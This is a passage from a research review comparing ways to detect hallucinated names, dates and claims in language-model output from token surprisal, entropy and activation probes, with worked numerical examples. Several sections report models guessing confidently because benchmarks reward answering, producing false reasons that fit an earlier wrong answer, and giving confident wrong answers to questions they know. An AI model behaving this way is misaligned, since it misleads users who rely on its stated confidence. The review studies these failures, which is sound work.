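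GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then turned these verdicts on statements into labels on words. Suppose Wikipedia supports "He was born on March 9, 1941" but not "He was born in Ramos Mejia". The date is then correct, the place is false, and the shared words "was born" count as correct. If a statement had no similar partner, its most informative words got its label and the rest counted as correct. Pronouns and neutral words such as "in" always counted as correct. The researchers checked all the labels themselves and changed few of them. (Agreement before and after was 0.94, on a scale where chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.)

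A unit labeled "false" may still be true, since Wikipedia leaves out a lot about the people it covers. The researchers searched Google where GPT-4o disagreed with FActScore, but mistakes that both made probably remain in the labels.

Errors were much more common in some kinds of words than in others:

| Kind of word | Share of all words | Share that belong to false units |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% |
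| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 15.1% | 11.7% |

Most of these rates are well above the 15% rate for units, presumably because false units, such as full dates, have more words than correct ones, such as "he". A preposition can belong to a false unit when it is part of a longer phrase. The rate for people's names was only 13.4%, probably because the user had supplied the name of the biography's subject.

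The error rate rose gradually from the start of a sentence to its end and was 25% in the middle. Some of this rise occurs because sentences in a biography often open with the subject's name, which came from the user, or with a pronoun, which the labelling rule treats as correct.

A checker could use these patterns without seeing the model's probabilities. More than a third of the numbers belonged to false units, so checking only the numbers would find false units much more often than checking at random.

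### Five scores on the biographies

Yeh and colleagues had other models read the biographies and compared five scores, averaging each one over the tokens of a unit. With Llama3-8B as the reader, the results were:

| Score | AUROC | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-Conditioned Probability | 0.57 | 0.25 | 15% | 100% |
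| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 38% | 66% |

The last two columns use the threshold that gave the best balance between precision and recall. Random guessing would have an average precision of 0.15, the share of units that are false. Surprisal's was only 0.02 higher. The best threshold for Claim-Conditioned Probability flagged every unit. That method still had a higher average precision than surprisal, so the units it ranked highest were probably false more often than those surprisal ranked highest.

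Focus's much higher AUROC of 0.78 doesn't establish that it can separate false names from true ones, because a filter that used no information about truth could do about as well. In the worked example in the labelling instructions, 15 of the 29 units are function words or punctuation marks, and all 15 are correct. Suppose that a biography has 120 units, of which 60 are correct function words or punctuation marks and 18 of the rest are false. A filter that gives those 60 a score of 0 and every other unit a score of 1 would rank the 18 false units above 60 of the 102 correct ones and tie them with the other 42. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC would be (60 + 21) / 102, or 0.79. Focus contains a similar filter, because it gives zero to every token that isn't a keyword.

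The mistakes Focus made fit this explanation. Yeh and colleagues found that it missed few errors in named entities but flagged many correct ones, including the word "American". It raised few false alarms on verbs and adverbs but missed many errors in them. SAR raised the fewest false alarms on most kinds of words but also missed the most errors, especially among names.

The journal version adds a reason for the false alarm on "A Bronx Tale". The sentence lists three films featuring the singer Taral Hicks, and any of them could have come first. *False Positives in Entity-Level Hallucination Detection* reports that such false alarms persisted across different calibration attempts, and suggests that combining token scores into one score per unit may lose important context.

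The AUROC of surprisal varied little with the model used to compute it, ranging from 0.54 to 0.62 across 17 models. The highest figure came from phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters, and Llama3-70B scored barely higher than Llama3-8B (0.574 against 0.568).

All five scores did poorly on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the units were false. This is partly because the same ranking has lower precision when there are fewer errors to find, so a score will look worse on a more accurate model even if it ranks that model's errors equally well.

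These results come from models scoring text that other models wrote, which Yeh and colleagues defend with a separate experiment. They had Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-9B write biographies, then compared each model's scores on its own biographies with the scores from six other models. Correlations ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 for surprisal and from 0.80 to 0.98 for entropy.

A high correlation between two models' surprisal is evidence that they agree on the text as a whole, but weaker evidence that they agree on the errors. Grammar and common phrases make many tokens easy for every model to predict. Two models could agree on all of those tokens and disagree about the few names that one of them got wrong, and the correlation would still be high.

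### Models scored on their own answers

Obeso and colleagues tested models on text the models had generated. They worked mainly with two post-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. For long answers, they prompted the models to give as many names, numbers and dates as possible on specialised topics, famous people, research literature and landmark court cases.

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with web search, picked out the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer and looked for evidence. It marked each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations.

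A person searched for evidence on 50 of these items and agreed with the label on 84% of them. The researchers also took passages from Wikipedia, had a model reword them and plant 904 errors, and ran the labeller on the result. It caught 729 of the errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items that it picked out.

An item's score was the highest score of any token in it. For a single token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability, so ranking items by perplexity here is the same as ranking them by surprisal. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

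| Score | Long answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

In long answers, a false item had higher surprisal than a true one in about 71 of every 100 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.71. Both items in each pair were names, dates or similar details, so this result can't come from differences in surprisal between names and words like "he". A threshold that flagged 10% of the true items flagged 30% of the false ones. Llama-3.1-8B's surprisal did somewhat better on its own long answers, with an AUROC of 0.76 and a recall of 36%.

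Item length may still explain some of this. Half of the items had five tokens or fewer, but about one in ten had more than 13. A longer item has more chances to include a surprising token, which raises its maximum surprisal. The longest items were often false relations for which the labeller had marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946".

Surprisal and entropy did about equally well on the long answers, probably because the researchers generated them at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so a high-surprisal token rarely appears unless every candidate for that position has a low probability, which also makes entropy high.

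The researchers measured semantic entropy in a long answer by cutting the text just before each item and having the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 then grouped the continuations by meaning. Semantic entropy had no better an AUROC than surprisal, perhaps because some continuations went on to a different fact.

All three scores worked better on trivia. A trivia question determines which fact the answer must mention, so less of the surprisal comes from the choice of topic. The trivia figures are also likely to be higher than they would be on a random set of questions, because the test kept only the questions that each model got right on all five attempts or wrong on all five. A model that is right all five times usually gives the right answer a high probability, so few correct answers in the test would have had high surprisal.

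In the mathematics test, which had no names or dates to score, each solution got the score of its most surprising token and a label for whether its final answer was right. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.78 for the larger model and 0.71 for the smaller one.

### How a probe differs from surprisal

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe takes the activations from one layer (here about 95% of the way through the network), multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

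score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the function that converts the total into a score. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 1, 0.5 and −2, and b = 0, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the score is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

Obeso and colleagues trained the weights on about 25,000 labelled answers to make tokens in false items score high and other tokens score low. In a false item such as "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong, so they began by evaluating every token's score separately and gradually shifted to evaluating the highest score in each item.

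The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's weights, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. When training included a penalty for changing the model's probabilities, the smaller model's text stayed close in quality to the original, and the probe's AUROC on long answers was still 0.89.

The surprisal of "1932" comes from the model's prediction before the year is in the text. A probe reads the activations at "1932" itself, after the model has processed the year together with everything before it, so the probe could expose a mismatch that wasn't apparent in the prediction.

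Surprisal also combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing and topic, whereas a probe can give weight to activations that accompany factual errors and ignore those that accompany a choice of phrasing. The results on medical answers fit this explanation. The prompts for those answers came from HealthBench, which the researchers left out of training, although some training prompts also concerned medicine. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on both the long answers and the medical ones, while surprisal fell from 0.71 to 0.64. The activations evidently contain information related to truth that surprisal omits.

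But the comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled errors and surprisal was not. A probe might learn only that page numbers in citations are usually false and dates of famous battles are usually true. It would then do badly when comparing one date with another. Obeso and colleagues found broadly similar AUROCs within each common category, such as people, dates and organisations, so the probe can't be relying only on the kind of item.

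A probe can also learn the labeller's mistakes. Suppose an answer has 100 items, 20 of them false, and the labeller flags all 20 but also wrongly flags 15.8% of the other 80, or about 13. A perfect detector of falsehood would rank the 20 false items above everything else, but would rank the 13 no higher on average than the remaining 67. Measured against the labels, its AUROC would be (20 + 13 × 0.5) / 33, or 0.80. The probes scored higher, at 0.87 and 0.90, so they may have learned some of the labeller's mistakes.

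Perhaps far more than a fifth of the items were false, or the labeller was more accurate on real answers than on the planted errors. If neither is true, the probes must have learned to recognise correct items that this labeller tends to reject, such as obscure ones. Random labelling mistakes would also move surprisal's AUROC towards 0.5, so 0.71 may be an underestimate.

However, labelled examples don't guarantee good results. Obeso and colleagues also asked each model whether a given sentence in its answer contained a hallucination. This gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models on labelled sentences for this task improved the results only slightly.

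Probes also worked when one model processed another model's answers, typically with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own answers. The second model had no access to the first model's activations, so much of what a probe detects must come from the text itself or from facts that both models have learned. A probe's success therefore doesn't establish that a model can detect when it is guessing.

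With Llama-3.1-8B, entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on trivia (AUROC 0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy matched the probe on mathematics (both about 0.85). Even the LoRA probe detected only 72% of the false items in the larger model's long answers at a 10% false-alarm rate.

In one test, a LoRA probe stopped an answer as soon as any token scored above 0.5. On a set of hard factual questions, the accuracy of the answers that Llama-3.3-70B completed rose from 28% to 50%. But the model completed answers to only 19% of the questions, down from 76%, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to 10%.

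### Why the two studies disagree

Surprisal had an AUROC of 0.57 on the biographies and 0.71 to 0.76 on the long answers. The studies differ in at least five ways that could affect the AUROC, and neither study varied them one at a time.

The tests differ in how they combine the surprisals of a name's tokens. Suppose a false surname has four tokens with surprisals of 6, 0, 0 and 0 bits, and the word "with" has 2 bits. Averaging, as Yeh and colleagues do, gives the surname 1.5 bits and places it below "with". Taking the maximum, as Obeso and colleagues do, gives it 6 bits. The average hides the high first surprisal that one would expect if the model guessed the first token and then completed the name.

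Counting function words as units makes this worse. Only the biographies do so, and only there is "with" a competitor. Many function words don't have very low surprisal, because the sentence could have continued in other ways and they have no nearly certain later tokens to lower their average. If they did have very low surprisal, including them would raise the AUROC, as it does for the simple filter.

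In the long answers, the labels may make surprisal look better at detecting errors than it is. An obscure but real journal article is hard to find by searching, so the labeller may mark it as impossible to verify, and it then counts as false. Its title and page numbers are also likely to have high surprisal, so the test would record a correct detection even though the article exists.

The prompts probably matter too. When a prompt asks for as many specific details as possible, the model has to produce details it hasn't learned. If it invents a journal reference, it generates the volume and page numbers digit by digit, and no digit is much more likely than the others, so those numbers should have high surprisal. A short biography contains fewer details of this kind.

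The fifth difference is that other models scored the biographies, but this may not be the main cause. Fadeeva and colleagues also found that plain probability did little better than guessing on biographies by GPT-3.5-turbo. They scored claims instead of names, and their labels were noisy, so the comparison is rough.

### Later tests

Liang and Wang (2025) tried to repeat the comparison in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, using the same kind of labelled long answers with Qwen2.5-7B, and found that surprisal did no better than chance. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 and entropy 0.51, while a linear probe had 0.90. A probe with several layers, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, reached 0.95.

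These figures deserve little weight. For both probes, the reported accuracy equals the AUROC to four decimal places, although the two measures are calculated differently and would rarely match. The linear probe's result is also well above the 0.84 that Obeso and colleagues obtained with the same model on the same kind of prompt. Still, the perplexity result is worth repeating independently.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combine the average and maximum entropy of an answer's tokens. They argue that the average alone loses information because many certain tokens can hide one very uncertain one. Across ten models and eight sets of questions, their score did best among methods that need only the probabilities from a single pass through the model. The maximum helped here as well, which is consistent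 with the idea that averaging hides uncertain tokens. But they tested the score on answers to questions, so the results don't show how well it would pick out one false name in a long biography.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to find false items as a model writes. One probe marks where a name or date begins and ends by predicting whether each token belongs to the same item as the token before it. Another then predicts whether the whole item is a hallucination, and two more evaluate the model's attempts to correct or retract it. Locating items separately from checking their truth avoids a problem in the earlier studies, which used one score for both.

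The best figures for a model's surprisal on its own names and dates still come from Llama models released in 2024. A newer model may have learned many of the facts those models guessed, which would remove some of the errors with the highest surprisal. The remaining errors could be harder to find if a larger share of them have low surprisal.

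## Which tokens of a false passage are surprising

Surprisal can vary a great deal within a single name. Suppose a biography says that a footballer joined Ferencváros, a club in Budapest, when the player really joined Rapid Vienna. Suppose too that the model splits the false name into four tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fer | 0.10 | 3.32 |
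| enc | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| vár | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| os | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The first token determines which club is named. The other three only complete the spelling and would be just as predictable if the player had really joined Ferencváros. The name's surprisal averages 0.9 bits but reaches 3.3 on the first token. As in the earlier example of a false surname, the maximum shows uncertainty about the first token that the average hides.

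The gap between the average and the maximum grows with the title's length. If the same first token began an eight-token title and the other seven tokens were almost certain, the average would fall to about 0.4 bits and the maximum would stay at 3.3. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) starts from the average entropy of an answer's tokens but also notes that a single spike can indicate a hallucination even if the model was confident about everything else.

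The most surprising token isn't always the first. If a model splits "1932" into "19" and "32", the century may be nearly certain and the rest of the year a guess. Taking the maximum surprisal across both tokens would still detect the guess, but measuring only the first token would miss it.

### First and later tokens in marked errors

Testing whether real errors follow this pattern requires text with the start and end of each error marked. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a collection, which Yamada and Arase also used. Six models each did 2,965 tasks, which involved answering an everyday question from three passages, describing a business from a data table and reviews, or summarising a news article. Two people read each of the 17,790 responses and marked every stretch of text, or span, that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. They found at least one such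 span in 43% of the responses. Their agreement on the spans was 78.8%, and a third review settled the larger differences.

The labels record whether the source supports the text, so a true detail that the source doesn't mention still counts as a hallucination. The start of a span can also be somewhat arbitrary. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but says the best pictures come between 24 and 30. A model advised booking "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked that whole phrase, although nothing in it conflicts with the source until "for the best pictures".

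In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used this collection to compare the first token of a hallucinated span with the later ones. They needed token probabilities, so they kept only the responses of the four open models (Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2) and recomputed each model's predictions on its own text. For each position in a span, they then tested how well several scores separated the hallucinated tokens at that position from the tokens outside the spans.

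Entropy and perplexity both had an AUROC close to 0.8 on the first token of a false span in all four models, but no score did much better than 0.5 on later tokens. The median span had six to eight tokens, depending on the model, so most tokens in a typical error were almost indistinguishable from correct text by these scores. The first-token results also varied widely between responses, so an overseer reading a single response can't rely on the average.

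Part of the difference may come from where spans start rather than from errors. A span usually starts at the beginning of a word or phrase, where any text has more possible continuations, while the comparison tokens include word endings and the middles of phrases. Snel and Oh checked whether correct tokens show a similar pattern by position, but they counted position from the start of the response. Comparing the first tokens of false phrases with the first tokens of correct ones would be more informative. Obeso and colleagues came closer to this by comparing names and dates with each other, and their AUROCs for surprisal were somewhat lower, at 0.71 and 0.76.

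In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) measured the lengths of the hallucinated spans in the whole collection, counting each word as one token. The median was five tokens. About one span in ten was a single token, and about one in eleven had more than 20. The next token was hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated token and 0.6% of the time after a supported one. This is mostly because annotators mark whole phrases, so it isn't evidence that one error causes another.

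Itkin also trained detectors on 33 measurements of each token, including whether it appears in the source, whether another model judges that its sentence contradicts the source, and its surprisal according to TinyLlama, a small model that hadn't written the text. The results were:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Surprisal alone | 0.55 |
| All measurements, one token at a time | 0.73 |
| All measurements, with neighbouring tokens in shuffled order | 0.79 |
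| All measurements, with neighbouring tokens in their real order | 0.84 |

Surprisal's low overall AUROC is compatible with a strong signal at the first token of each hallucinated span. The average span has 9.4 tokens, so only about one hallucinated token in nine begins a span. If the AUROC were 0.8 for first tokens and 0.5 for the others, the overall AUROC would be 0.53. The gain from neighbouring tokens suggests using evidence from one part of a span to identify the rest. But the network that scored 0.84 also read the text after each token, so it suits finished text better than text that a model is still writing.

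### The first token of a short answer

Short answers are a favourable case for looking at the first token, because the question settles which fact the model must give. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turned this into a score. The model answers once, always taking the most probable token. A program finds the first token with content, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". It takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy H:

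first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The confidence is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. If ten tokens share the probability equally, H is log 10, which is half of log 100, so the confidence is 0.5.

Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families) on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820. They also sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many had the same meaning as the original answer. This method, which is closely related to semantic entropy, scored 0.793. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number scored 0.700.

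The first token's advantage over the ten samples was statistically reliable in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as roughly matched. But using the first token takes much less computation, because it requires one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that the first token already contains most of the information in the samples.

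They acknowledge that all the questions were in English and had short answers, that the models were small, and that another language model judged the answers. They don't expect the score to catch wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence, and they warn that it may not work for long texts. They also didn't test the probability of the whole answer, so the results don't show that the first token is a better guide than the total or maximum surprisal. The model may not choose its answer until a later token. "New York" and "New Orleans", for example, first differ at the second token.

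In a biography, a program would first have to find where each fact begins, and the entropy there would partly reflect uncertainty about which topic comes next.

### How one error makes the next probable

Suppose the footballer's biography continues with a false sentence, "The player then moved to Budapest". Before the model named a club, it gave Ferencváros a probability of about 10%. If the model would have mentioned Budapest only after naming Ferencváros, then Budapest also had a probability of at most 10% at that point, which is a surprisal of at least 3.3 bits. After "Ferencváros" appears in the text, "Budapest" might have a probability of 98% and a surprisal of only 0.03 bits. The model's uncertainty about the club therefore raises surprisal at the club's name but barely raises it at the details that follow from the club. This effect could produce the pattern that Yeh and colleagues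 found within sentences, where surprisal was higher near the start and errors were more common near the end.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how strong this effect could be in ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked the models yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. More than 95% of the time, the models answered "Yes" or "No" before giving reasons. GPT-4 answered that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. But when the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it doesn't. When asked about their false reasons separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

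Both models made far fewer mistakes when told to think step by step before answering, so this problem should matter less for models that reason first. The experiment didn't measure surprisal, but it shows that a model can produce a false statement to fit its earlier text and still reject that statement when asked about it separately. For such errors, asking the model about each claim separately could reveal more than measuring the claim's surprisal in context.

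That check depends on the model having the relevant knowledge. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers to obscure questions from three models, corrected the first wrong fact in each, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the drop can't be attributed to the correction being true. When asked for the first fact on its own, the models gave the right answer in only two of the 111 cases.

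Evidence from ordinary biographies also suggests that an error doesn't spread to everything after it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then made the first sentence false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. When the model continued from the false sentence, the share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence and rose slightly over the whole continuation. But an actor's birth date hardly affects which films he made, whereas a wrong club largely determines the city, league and teammates that follow.

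Zhao and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts, which they call weak. But with 9% of facts wrong, this means that a fact has roughly an 18% chance of being wrong after an error and an 8% chance after a correct fact. This is compatible with *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), in which a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. The ratio rose with the size of the model, although larger models made fewer errors overall. In both studies, errors could cluster simply because the model is less reliable on one part of the subject. The Harrison Ford experiment supports that explanation, at least for details that don't depend on each other.

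Errors that follow another error are harder to detect. In Chakrabarti's tests on the Qwen3 models, entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim, then fell halfway back within a single token. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run, and these later claims were almost four times as common. The difference between the model's predictions and those of a larger model took three to five tokens to halve, so a second model could give a checker a signal that lasts slightly longer, though still only a few tokens.

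Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for the point at which true and false answers to the same prompt diverge. A small model (1.5 billion parameters) gave both true and false answers to 27 of 61 prompts, and in nearly all the cases analysed, its predictions diverged right after the first token of the answer. Copying activations from a false run into a true one made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying them from a true run into a false one corrected the answer in at most 33.3%. Each figure comes from only 24 trials. The controls covered only the corrections, so some of the damage to true answers may have occurred because copying in activations from any other run would disrupt the model.

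### What a flag can locate

High surprisal often indicates where an error begins, but even an AUROC of 0.8 at first tokens means that many errors are missed when they begin. Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measured how soon a detector can raise an alarm while a model is still writing, using the same kind of measurements on RAGTruth and allowing one false alarm per 100 correct tokens. The fastest detector caught 24% of the first errors, on average 11.5 tokens after they began. Another caught 40% but took 17.9 tokens on average. Half of the error spans have five tokens or fewer, so many errors would end before the alarm.

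False alarms are also common because only about six in every 1,000 supported tokens in this collection come just before the start of an error. A detector that caught 30% of those errors would raise about five or six false alarms for every correct one.

A flag gives little information about where the error ends. Surprisal can drop at the second token of a false name and stay low through a sentence that depends on it. A checker who finds that the player never joined Ferencváros still needs to check the city, the league and the trophies that follow, even if they are unsurprising. Focus, the method that passes doubt from earlier words to later ones, is meant to automate this step, but it also marks correct names as doubtful.

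The error that a reader acts on may come well after the token flagged as surprising. Suppose a summary says that a lease began on 1 March, when it really began on 1 May, and that the tenant may leave after six months, on 1 September. "March" may have been surprising, but "September" follows from it by arithmetic and could have almost no surprisal. A tenant who relied on the September date would move out two months too early.

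## False statements made with high probability

In the lease summary, "September" has low surprisal because an earlier error made it likely. Other false statements have low surprisal without any earlier error, and some of them would still occur even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, gives 900 of them a probability of 98% and gives the other 100 a probability of 70%. If each claim is one token, the surprisals are 0.03 and 0.51 bits. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 18 claims in the first group and 30 in the second are false. A checker with time for 100 claims would check the second group and find 30 of the 48 errors. The other 18 are scattered among 900 claims with the same surprisal, so the checker would have to verify about 50 claims to find each one.

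Now suppose a better model gives 990 claims a probability of 98% and only ten a probability of 70%. It makes about 23 errors, fewer than half as many as the weaker model, but about 20 of them are among the claims it gave 98%. As a model learns more, a larger share of its errors will have low surprisal, unless its confident claims also become more reliable.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

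A base model learns to predict text, so its probabilities can match what people write and still be wrong about the world. If 90% of the texts that name the first singer of "Hound Dog" wrongly name Elvis Presley, a perfect predictor of those texts gives "Elvis" a probability of 90%, or a surprisal of 0.15 bits. Further training on the same texts would not correct the error, because 90% already matches how often they name Elvis.

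Language models can repeat errors from their training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this "garbage in, garbage out" and cites several studies in which it happened. The paper adds that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Its theorems assume that the training text contains no errors, so they don't cover repeated falsehoods.

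### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model will make errors even if its training text is entirely true. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof uses an old statistical estimate, due to Good and Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 reports of lunches, and 5,000 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. About half of all future reports will then describe lunches that are not in the training text. A calibrated model has to match this, so it gives about half its probability to lunches it has never seen. Nothing in the training text indicates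 which of these took place, and the possible lunches vastly outnumber the real ones. About half of the lunch reports the model writes will therefore be false. In general:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as the ratio of possible falsehoods to facts increases. The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

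The same reasoning gives no statistical cause for errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that when models invent article titles, the cause may be something else, such as limited capacity.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compare writing answers with the easier task of judging them. In the judging task, half the answers are valid and half are random errors, and a program accepts an answer if the model's probability for it exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that:

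error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own answers that the program would accept and the share of answers in the training distribution that it would accept. Ordinary training keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of the accepted answers up or down.

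For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower and depends on the size of the training set. With δ at zero, it is about 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for one million.

*Innovation* (2026) starts from the 2023 theorem but notes that one version of the theorem's bound no longer gives a useful minimum once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which the relation between the error rate, the share of facts seen once and miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate but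 predicts the actual rate poorly.

These theorems don't imply that the errors are confident. A calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday would spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, and whichever date it wrote would have a surprisal of 8.5 bits. A checker who follows surprisal would find that error easily. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates, which suggests that no single date had a high probability.

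The theorems also concern the probability of a fact, summed over all the ways of wording it, whereas surprisal is calculated for each token. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated at the token level but write mostly gibberish.

### How training for a score lowers surprisal

Kalai and colleagues explain why post-training may not remove guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model in advance that errors carry a penalty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

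The same incentive can also reduce the surprisal of a guess. Suppose a base model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and these match how often each answer is right. Sampling answers with these probabilities scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 points on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.40. Training for the score therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%. Its surprisal falls from 1.3 bits to almost zero, but it is still right only 40% of the time.

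Both papers reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was much worse afterwards. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work with Kalai as "entirely theoretical", so experiments would have to measure the size of the effect in written answers.

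### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A confident error might just repeat something false in the training data. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tried to exclude such cases by studying only questions that a model could answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with more natural prompts.

Both studies counted a model as knowing an answer only if it answered the question correctly in all six attempts, one taking the most probable token at each step and five using random sampling. In *HACK*, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed this test on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions.

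The experimenters then asked the same questions after a different introduction. In the first study, one introduction was a child's request for help with a school project, and the other was a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* added plain requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Depending on the model and the introduction, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had passed. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

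*HACK* checked whether the six-answer test measured knowledge by adjusting the models' activations in a direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones. The adjustment adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had passed, compared with 5% to 7% on questions it had always failed.

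They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they used equal numbers of wrong and correct answers and chose the threshold that minimised the total number of certain wrong answers and uncertain correct ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, compared with 10% to 40% in the first study.

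An answer can count as "certain" here at a fairly low probability. In one example from the first study, the threshold for the base model Mistral-7B was a probability of 0.5, which allows up to 1 bit of surprisal. Any imperfect score will also count some errors as certain, even at its best threshold. The percentages are also shares of a small group, the errors on known questions. If a model gets 5% of 1,000 known questions wrong and 20% of those errors are certain, it makes ten certain errors.

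Simhi and colleagues present good evidence that such errors are not just noise. Using first-token probability to measure certainty on Natural Questions, they compared the high-certainty errors that different introductions produced. The overlap between two such sets (errors in both divided by errors in either) averaged 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Some questions therefore tend to draw a confident error however the user introduces them, so rephrasing the request is an unreliable way to expose it.

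Both studies found that post-training made this problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher. In the post-trained version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

### Five models before and after post-training

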